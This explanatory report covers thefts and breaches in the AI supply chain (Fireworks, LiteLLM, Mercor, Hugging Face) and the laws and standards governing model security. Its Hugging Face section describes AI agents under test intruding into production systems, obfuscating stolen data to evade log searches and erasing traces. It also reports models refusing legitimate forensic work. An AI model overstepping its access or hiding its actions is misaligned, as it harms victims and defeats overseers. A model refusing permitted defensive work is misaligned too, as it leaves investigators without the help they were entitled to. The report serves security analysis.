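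Cursor had applied least privilege to the key, which let Fireworks read the records but not change them. This precaution failed because the records contained credentials, which gave the attacker who stole this training data the means to tamper with software on other people's computers. Removing the credentials before sharing the records would have stopped the attack at the third step. Cursor has since begun to restrict its suppliers' credentials to expected locations. The same restriction might have protected Uber's drivers, unless the intruder was working from inside Fireworks' network. Mercor, a supplier of training data, also exposed its customers that year.

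### The trade in stolen access

Fireworks linked the misuse of its credentials to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a business known as LLMjacking. A thief takes a key that a company uses to pay for a model. Resellers then route their customers' requests through that key, usually at a discount, and the company gets the bill. Google's threat researchers say some groups specialise in stealing keys and pass them to others to sell.

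Greig reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some organisations had lost $1 million by the time they cut off the thieves. At $100,000 a day, losses would reach $1 million in ten days if nobody checked the account. A spending limit would stop the loss sooner, but it would also shut out the company's own staff once the thieves had used up the allowance.

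This trade is in some ways the reverse of stealing weights. The buyer needs no processors of their own and can use models whose weights have not leaked, but loses access when the owner cancels the key. The trade also helps explain why the group targeted Fireworks. The open models that Fireworks runs are free to download, so a criminal has no reason to steal them, but running them costs money. The group may have come for keys and processor time, and taken the customers' datasets and weights because they were within reach.

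### Protection after the copy, and copying without the file

An owner who cannot get the file back may still be able to sue whoever profits from it. A Beijing ruling reported in April 2026 protected a model's structure and parameters under competition law. An unfair competition claim can avoid the question of whether copyright, which protects human expression, covers weights, which are numbers that a program computes. It may also help an owner who could not satisfy a trade secret law like the one Google relied on, because it is difficult to claim that a file is secret after thousands of strangers have downloaded it. But the claim requires an identifiable competitor with assets, so it would not have helped Meta against anonymous 4chan users.

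Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so protecting the weights doesn't prevent it. US agencies issued a warning about it in September 2026. Alpaca is a small, cheap example. The Stanford group spent just under $500, most of the project's cost, on generating 52,000 sample instructions and answers with an OpenAI model. Fine-tuning LLaMA on them took three hours, and the result imitated the OpenAI model's manner of answering. A model trained this way learns only what the questions bring out, so it is usually an imperfect copy. The owner can look for accounts that ask unusually many or unusually systematic questions. A limit on outgoing data won't help much, because 52,000 short answers are a few dozen megabytes at most and look like ordinary use.

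### Whether open weights make theft matter less

Stealing a model may seem hardly worth the trouble if capable ones are free. Zuckerberg's *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) makes a related argument, that a model fits on a thumb drive, most technology companies guard theirs poorly, and America's adversaries are good at espionage. He concluded that keeping models closed would not stop those adversaries and would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies.

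In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask how much risk an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or a web search. The same test is useful for theft, with the best free model as the baseline. By that standard, the LLaMA leak added some risk for four and a half months, until Llama 2 was released, and almost none afterwards. Someone who stole a model today that was no better than the free ones would gain even less.

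The comparison is different for a model that its developer has not released, which may be well ahead of anything free. The developer may be holding it back because testing is unfinished or because it is too good at something like breaking into computers. An early internal version may also not yet be trained to refuse harmful requests. An open release gives defenders the model on the same day as attackers, but after a secret theft defenders don't have it and don't know they need to prepare for its use. Free models may eventually catch up, but until then the thief has an advantage that the owner cannot take away.

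Specialised models are another exception, and the weights at Fireworks are probably among them. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a free model to spot fraudulent payments. Unlike the free original, the stolen fine-tuned model would let a thief test payments in private until one gets through, and perhaps recover customers' details it has memorised.

Zuckerberg's argument is strongest as a criticism of companies that keep a model closed but guard it badly. It is a much weaker reason to leave a closed model unguarded, since even Zuckerberg does not propose to release everything. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

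## Data taken through suppliers and shared platforms: Mercor and Hugging Face in 2026

Uber and Notion had chosen to give Fireworks AI their data, but a company can also lose data through software that one of its suppliers installed and that was written by people it has no contract with. In March 2026 criminals tampered with a free security scanner, used it to tamper with a free programming library, and used the library to get into Mercor, a start-up that prepares training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In July intruders used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets.

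### From a security scanner to Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce this data. Like many companies, it used LiteLLM, free software that connects programs to AI services from different providers. The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that scans software for security flaws.

LiteLLM's build system, which tests each new version and prepares it for release, ran the code scanner Trivy automatically without specifying a version, so when a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, the build system installed the tampered copy. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, name two further weaknesses in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). Every step of the build shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing releases were stored there permanently. Trivy could therefore read those credentials as well as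 the code it needed to scan.

The attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available from 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. The attackers had bypassed the normal release process, so a user who checked the project's public source code would not have found the malicious lines.

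The added code searched each computer for passwords and for keys to cloud services, databases and other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own.

Forty minutes is long enough to reach a lot of computers, because programmers and automated systems download LiteLLM millions of times a day. If the figure is 3 million, to take a round number:

3,000,000 downloads × 40 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes = about 83,000 downloads

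Many of those would have been repeat downloads by the same company, or requests for an older version. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). But CloudSEK says its figures are a reconstruction of exposure and still need independent checking, so they are not a count of organisations that lost data.

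Users were unaffected if they had set their systems to install one exact, older version of LiteLLM, a precaution called pinning. LiteLLM had pinned the components of the ready-made package it offers customers, and that package was safe, but it had not pinned its own scanner.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the extortionists claimed

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter of 25 June to the experts who work for it, states that the malware let someone into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March. The intruder downloaded personal information. Mercor does not explain which stolen credential gave access to which system, so only the company's statement links the malware to the stolen data. The letter also calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", a description that fits Trivy instead. This is probably a mistake, since Mercor told Fortune in April that it was a victim of the attack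 on LiteLLM.

Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked" the intruder. LiteLLM had published a warning by 25 March, and in its notice it tells anyone who ran the malicious versions to replace every credential on the affected machines immediately. The intruder still had access to Mercor until 30 March. Six days is much shorter than the 267 days that IBM found for the average supplier breach, but most victims don't get a public warning of where to look.

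Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, said it had Mercor's data and published samples of it. Nobody has explained how Lapsus$ got the data, though researchers at the security firm Wiz believe TeamPCP had begun working with the gang. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports a claim of as much as four terabytes of data, while The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes.

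| | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by Lapsus$ or reported without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | No figure | Hundreds of gigabytes, or up to four terabytes |
| Personal information | Downloaded; each person's letter gives the types | Database records and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems |
| Company files | No details | Source code, internal messages and support tickets |
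| Customers' datasets and secret AI projects | No details | Possibly exposed |

The claimed four terabytes is physically possible, since the transfer would take about nine hours at 1 gigabit per second and the intruder had six days. But extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, and a few samples can't show the size of the whole collection.

The unconfirmed report about customers' projects matters most to the AI laboratories. A custom dataset shows what a laboratory wants its next model to learn, and perhaps where its current one is weak. Mercor worked for several competing laboratories, so one breach could reveal the plans of all of them, though nobody has publicly shown that this one did.

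### The consequences for Mercor

Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions by late April. Both entries are short AI-written summaries, so they are better evidence that these events happened than of the details.

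The lawsuits concern weak security, but contractors also allege that Mercor broke privacy and labour laws in how it collected their data, monitored them and shared the results. The exposed material reportedly includes computer screenshots and biometrics, which are measurements of the body such as a face scan. If the contractors are right, Mercor could have reduced the damage by collecting less data, whatever software it used.

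Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April, but the letter with its findings is dated 87 days after the intruder's access ended. The letter offers two years of free credit monitoring. That can alert people to a loan taken out in their name, but it doesn't help with a stolen face scan, which, unlike a password, its owner can't replace.

Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

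### LiteLLM is compromised again

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, separated the stages of its build and promised to use short-lived credentials for releases. In October an attacker published another malicious version. The company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traces the October attack to a different part of the business.

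On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put a master key in a public file on GitHub. The company soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but it never cancelled this one. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to open an experimental tool for running AI agents. The agents were meant to propose changes to code, and for that the tool held a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The token gave control of every project in the account, which is much more access than an agent needs to propose changes.

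The attacker used the token to steal others, including two engineers' tokens. Normally, one engineer had to start a release and a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. Earlier that week, to publish fixes faster, the company had relaxed the rule so that any other engineer could approve the release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. A two-person rule like this requires two accounts to agree, so one person who controls both can satisfy it. Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule altogether, but using separate accounts attracted less attention.

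The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM froze it on PyPI at 13:23, but the ready-made packages, which had been safe in March, stayed available until 14:20 because staff had to wake the few people who could remove them. Limiting that access to a small group is usually sensible, but someone in the group has to be on call.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be run with stolen cloud credentials. This suggests the same trade in stolen access that Fireworks AI encountered. Martin wrote on 26 October that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to this release.

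LiteLLM began signing its ready-made packages after the March attack, but signatures would not have helped in October, because the attacker used the official release system and the malicious release could carry a genuine signature. Waiting a day before installing any new version would have protected users in both attacks. Dholakia and Jaff had planned such a delay for the components that LiteLLM itself installs. Waiting also means that urgent security fixes arrive a day late, and it protects users only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime.

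### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

The Mercor breach may also have helped some people use an AI model without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic limited access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their defences first. Mozilla, for example, used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

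*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group got access to the model on the day of the announcement. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group reportedly used the contractor's access and then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

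If so, the contractor's access was the way in and the information from Mercor was a hint. The timing fits, since the intruder was in Mercor's systems until 30 March. But the connection rests on Bloomberg's report. Anthropic said only that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's environment, without mentioning Mercor. No conclusion from its investigation is publicly known.

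If all the group still needed was a correct guess, the contractor's account probably had more access than the job required. The Dutch tax authority made a similar mistake when it gave its fraud list a new web address but left the old permissions in place.

Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people using the model, not copying its weights, although the article's headline uses the word "leaked". Anthropic could therefore still cut them off, which Meta could not do to anyone who had downloaded LLaMA. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since the first day and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

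David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, said that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. He gave no evidence. The episode suggests that a determined intelligence service might have been able to get in, but not that one did.

### Why supplier access is hard to limit

The more suppliers hold a company's data, the more likely it is that one of them will lose it. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 2% chance of a breach in any year and that the breaches are independent:

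10 suppliers: 1 − 0.98^10 = 18% chance of at least one breach

50 suppliers: 1 − 0.98^50 = 64% chance of at least one breach

Breaches at different suppliers are correlated because many suppliers install the same free software. A laboratory might split a secret project between two suppliers so that neither knows all of it, then have both halves stolen on the same day because both suppliers used LiteLLM.

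A customer can check a supplier's security before signing a contract, but it rarely knows every component the supplier's programmers install, let alone the scanner that checks one of those components. It has more control over the data and access it gives the supplier. It can remove project names, send only the data for the current task, require the supplier to delete that data afterwards, and give each supplier a separate credential that expires when the work ends. However, a laboratory cannot withhold the most revealing information from Mercor's experts, because they have to know what the model is supposed to learn in order to write training examples.

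### A dataset that ran code at Hugging Face

Mercor was attacked through software it had chosen to install, whereas Hugging Face was attacked through files from strangers, which its business requires it to accept. Its computers automatically open and process the datasets that users upload. In July 2026 intruders exploited this to run their own code on one of the processing machines, which Hugging Face calls workers. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, about 700 of them according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026).

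Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a much longer account on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The Italian technology firm noze went through the longer account in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

The agents first extracted secrets from a worker through a dataset's settings, which specify where the worker finds the data, usually on the web. The agents instead entered the location of files on the worker itself, and it returned their contents, including passwords and its own source code. Hugging Face checked web addresses against a list of permitted ones, but the check didn't cover local files.

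The agents then wrote commands into a part of the settings that the worker used as a template (text with gaps for a program to fill in), and the worker ran the commands. Lilli's software had the same basic flaw of treating a stranger's text as an instruction.

According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, a Saturday. Most of what they did from then on relied on credentials that they found along the way:

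- Credentials from the cloud service let them request further identity tokens. They also found the key that the system used to sign such tokens, so they could make valid ones themselves.
- They gained full control of a worker's underlying machine and set up copies of their program on eleven machines.
- A network key connected them to a private company network with 181 enrolled devices.
- One credential, shared by several clusters, gave them administrator rights over all of those clusters because of a configuration error.

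A single wrong setting therefore opened several groups of machines at once. noze considers such ordinary mistakes more instructive than the agents' technical skill. Most of the agents' recorded actions, about 17,600 over four and a half days, failed, but the agents could make another attempt almost immediately.

Several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts, but nobody gave them enough priority or connected them until the intrusion was well under way. The company cut off access on 13 July. It has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

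The agents read five customer datasets. Hugging Face found that these seemed to contain exercises and solutions from two tests of hacking ability (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The agents also read records of users' searches. Hugging Face found no other access to customers' content.

### What "no evidence of tampering" covers

In its first announcement, Hugging Face said that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users run on the site. This statement did not cover private or internal files, or whether anything had been copied. The company made it three days after the intrusion ended, while still checking whether customers' data was affected.

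noze reports that the agents obtained write access to Hugging Face's source code through an application connected to GitHub, and proposed a change to see how the release system would respond. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to the code or to the automated steps that build it. The published software packages also matched their expected checksums. This is stronger evidence than finding no sign of tampering, because an altered package would have failed the check.

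Someone who can change the code that delivers the models might be able to make it deliver altered ones, even without write access to the models stored on the site. The result of the code review therefore matters to people who download models too.

As at McKinsey, a finding of "no evidence" depends on the logs, and Hugging Face's were hard to read. The agents had scrambled their messages, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out the key. They also recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used, which victims of a break-in can seldom do. But the agents spent part of the last day removing traces, and Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

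The investigators needed AI to get through so much material. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work" because it resembled an attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, so they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another supplier.

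As the investigation went on, Hugging Face became firmer in its reassurances, and by 27 July it was saying that no customer-facing models or packages had been affected and that the only customer datasets involved were the five that the agents had read. Fireworks AI, by contrast, had to withdraw its early reassurance after a month. Hugging Face's account is still the victim's own, with contributions from OpenAI. The company hired outside forensic specialists, but noze noted after the second report that no independent forensic confirmation had appeared.

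Users who downloaded a model before 9 July can check it without relying on anyone's logs, by comparing the checksum of their copy with that of the same version on the site now. The developer who uploaded the model can do the same with the original.

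## What laws and security standards require

Comparing checksums before using a model from Hugging Face is voluntary, as are most of the other precautions that would have limited these incidents. In the European Union, however, developers of the largest models have had a legal duty to secure them since August 2025. Companies and their critics usually refer to a five-level scale from the research institute RAND when they discuss how well a developer guards its weights.

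### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published after interviewing about 30 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. The methods range from cracking passwords to bribery and military takeover. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of someone else's device.

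The experts estimated how easily five kinds of attacker could use each method. RAND then worked out what it would take to stop each kind, which produced the five levels. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, least privilege, access logs |
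| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, security tests by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that lets them use the weights but makes copying hard, decoys to expose intruders |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, weights that stay encrypted while the model runs |
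| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

Level 3 is the first to cover a thief like Ding, because level 2 relies on employees being honest. To reach a level, a company must guard against every method available to the attackers that level covers. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve.

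The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority.

RAND's security levels address only theft, not data poisoning or other tampering, so a company could reach level 4 and still train on falsified scans or let one employee rewrite a system prompt. RAND does not offer the levels as a formal standard, so a company that claims to meet one has no certificate to prove it.

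### Which level the leading laboratories meet

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, rates the leading companies' security at roughly level 3 but does not assess each company separately. Its most specific evidence is about Anthropic, which already uses one level 4 measure: blocking any program that is not on an approved list. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does this through its network, while level 4 requires the limit to be in the hardware.

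Anthropic measures itself against its own standard, ASL-3, which it first applied in May 2025 to its model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025)). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a company document, this standard should stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through software flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic says no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop these attackers.

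RAND's level 3 covers insiders. Anthropic's standard used to exclude only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but on 14 May 2025, shortly before it launched Claude Opus 4, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, according to the policy's history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The amended policy counted anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights as sophisticated, regardless of skill, which might include an ordinary engineer.

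Level 3 therefore plausibly describes Anthropic's defences against outside criminals, but the company does not claim as much protection against its own staff. Some of the ten controls in the August report would also hinder insiders, such as a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls in the published list and did not identify which six.

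Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale directly and recommends security levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do. In 2025 the company said it had reached level 2. OpenAI had not then said which kinds of attacker its security could stop.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 rules, objects that a developer that only has to convince itself can always do so if the matter is important enough.

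### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act took effect in August 2024 and applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market. It places its main security duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems and the largest general-purpose models. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews (2025)).

Article 10 requires the developer of a high-risk system to keep track of where the system's data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned it. The data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The developer must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. Such a check might have caught the nationality indicator in the Dutch childcare benefit model.

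Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how it behaves. Where appropriate, the developer must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The wording on data poisoning applies regardless of who does it, so it could cover an employee who falsifies labels, even though an employee is not obviously a "third party".

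The word "appropriate" is too vague to test against, and the EU expected technical standards to make it concrete. The standards were late, which was one reason for postponing the duties, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The law postponing the duties appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)) and took effect three days later. The law did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

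| | High-risk systems (Articles 10 and 15) | Largest general-purpose models (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as many medical devices | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who checks | Usually the developer before sale, then mainly national authorities | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

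High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives developers an incentive to launch before the duties begin.

The same law makes it easier to use personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A developer who doesn't know which applicants belong to a minority cannot compare how the system treats them and other applicants.

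### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers who released such models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still satisfy Article 55 and show the AI Office how it does so by other means.

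Under the security commitment, a signatory has to specify which attackers its defences should stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It must also:

- keep a register of every device and place where it stores unreleased weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit
- run background checks on people who could gain access to them
- check training data for signs of tampering
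- have independent reviewers test its security.

This is close to RAND's level 3, plus some protection against tampering. Anthropic could argue that its defences against insiders with less access satisfy the Code, but the AI Office is not known to have decided whether they do.

The Code exempts a model from these protections if a more capable one is already publicly available to download. A thief would gain little from stealing the exempt model. For other models, signatories must report a theft of weights to the AI Office within five days of learning about it.

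The Code also expects developers to keep improving. It asks for a safety framework that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted by METR, 2025, a non-profit that evaluates AI models). This prevents companies from settling for whatever their competitors do, but gives them no fixed target.

### Guidance and law in the United States

On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published detailed voluntary guidance on protecting AI data, with partners from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The full text, available from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), recommends ten practices. For example, organisations should record the origin of data in a log that nobody can secretly rewrite,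 and each person who changes a dataset should sign the new version. Signed changes would have shown who altered which entry on the Dutch fraud list.

The agencies also advise organisations to consider requiring anyone who supplies data or models to certify that the material contains no known compromised data. This certification doesn't cover compromised data the supplier is unaware of. For public datasets that consist of web addresses, the agencies recommend checksums. They estimate that an attacker can often buy enough expired addresses to poison one of these datasets for about $1,000, and in one case for $60.

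CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" organisations to review the advice. No agency checks whether they follow it, and they face no penalty if they don't.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has imposed duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by outsiders or their own staff. The law's text is in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

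SB 53 does not set a minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The company is also allowed to black out details that would help an attacker. Outsiders cannot easily check a plan they can only partly read, so enforcement may depend on employees. The law forbids companies from punishing employees who handle safety risks if they report a violation.

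Developers normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. A theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied an unreleased model and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state, but a signatory to the EU's Code would have five days to report the theft. Legislators narrowed the definitions of several kinds of incident to cover only those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. A developer with annual revenue of 500 million would risk a fine of up to 15 million euros in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California.

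A US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required developers to get a licence before sending the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations abroad, with exceptions for companies from close allies. Wilful violations could have led to up to 20 years in prison under existing export law. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, saying it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. The department kept its other export powers.

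### Whether strict controls cost too much

The department's reason is the usual objection to strict security. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow people down. Some said that a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on outgoing data very useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

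According to RAND, most people who work with a model need to run it but don't need to copy its weights. A company can give hundreds of researchers a program for testing and adapting the model without letting any of them download the weights. This approach works well for protecting weights but less well for protecting designs, because a model's design is small enough for an engineer to remember and many people need to know it to do their jobs.

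Higher security levels slow work more, though how much is uncertain. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) reports building prototypes of its main systems under extreme security to measure the slowdown. It has not published the result. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company postponed part of this study by four and a half months to work on more ordinary improvements. The company aims to complete most of those improvements by July 2027.

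A company that accepts such costs alone may fall behind its competitors, which is an argument for a common rule. Competitors in countries without the rule would still have an advantage.

For a small firm the difficulty is fixed costs. At level 2, RAND expects qualified security staff to be available at all times. If that means someone at work around the clock, it takes about four people:

168 hours in a week ÷ 40 hours per person = 4.2 people

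Four people would be a fifth of a 20-person start-up but 0.1% of a 4,000-person laboratory. The start-up could pay an outside service or have its engineers take turns on call, which is cheaper but slower. Other basic controls, such as multifactor authentication and cancelling exposed keys, cost little at any size.

Supporters of SB 53 say that it helps innovation. In a California State Senate press release, the head of the investment firm Omidyar Network says that "smart guardrails don't slow innovation—they supercharge it", but offers no evidence. The law's revenue threshold is a better defence, because it exempts small firms entirely. The AI Act, by contrast, lowers the maximum fine for small firms, but a three-person company that sells CV-sorting software will still have to meet Articles 10 and 15, because those duties depend on what the system does, not on who makes it.

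Exempting small firms has a price too. LiteLLM was a start-up, and a key that it forgot to cancel exposed its users to attack.

### What falls between the rules

Few of these duties apply to internal business assistants such as McKinsey's Lilli. Searching documents and answering consultants' questions is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, although using the assistant to evaluate staff could be. Article 55 and SB 53 apply to the developers of the largest models, not to businesses that build tools on them. Data protection law covers any personal information in the chats, and trade-secret law gives a firm a reason to guard its documents, but neither specifically requires the firm to protect the assistant's instructions.

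The rules focus on the model and its weights, even for chatbots whose developers they cover, such as Grok. None explicitly requires a second person to approve a change to the system prompt.

The laws also leave a gap around data suppliers. Article 10 of the AI Act makes the developer of a high-risk system responsible for its data, but places no direct duty on the company that prepared the data. Mercor's customers build general-purpose models, so Article 10 would not usually apply to their training data. SB 53 requires a plan to protect weights, but not datasets. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with the suppliers of their tools and components, but it exempts most free and open-source tools, which would include LiteLLM.

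A supplier's weakness can also let outsiders use a model without exposing its weights. Anthropic's August report describes apparent unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Contractors at data-labelling companies found a flaw in a data collection platform and used it to obtain a key to the model. They did not reach the weights and nobody was hurt, so SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the incident.

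Companies that run or adapt models for others, such as Fireworks AI, may hold many customers' weights without having trained a large model themselves. SB 53's main duties also do not apply to a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, however capable its models are. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers whose models take more than 10^25 calculations to train, if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These rules would cover the laboratory, but not the hosting company or the data supplier.

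Contracts can cover some of what the laws omit. A customer can require a supplier to limit access, delete data after use and report a breach within a day. But only the customer can enforce those terms, and a small customer may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.
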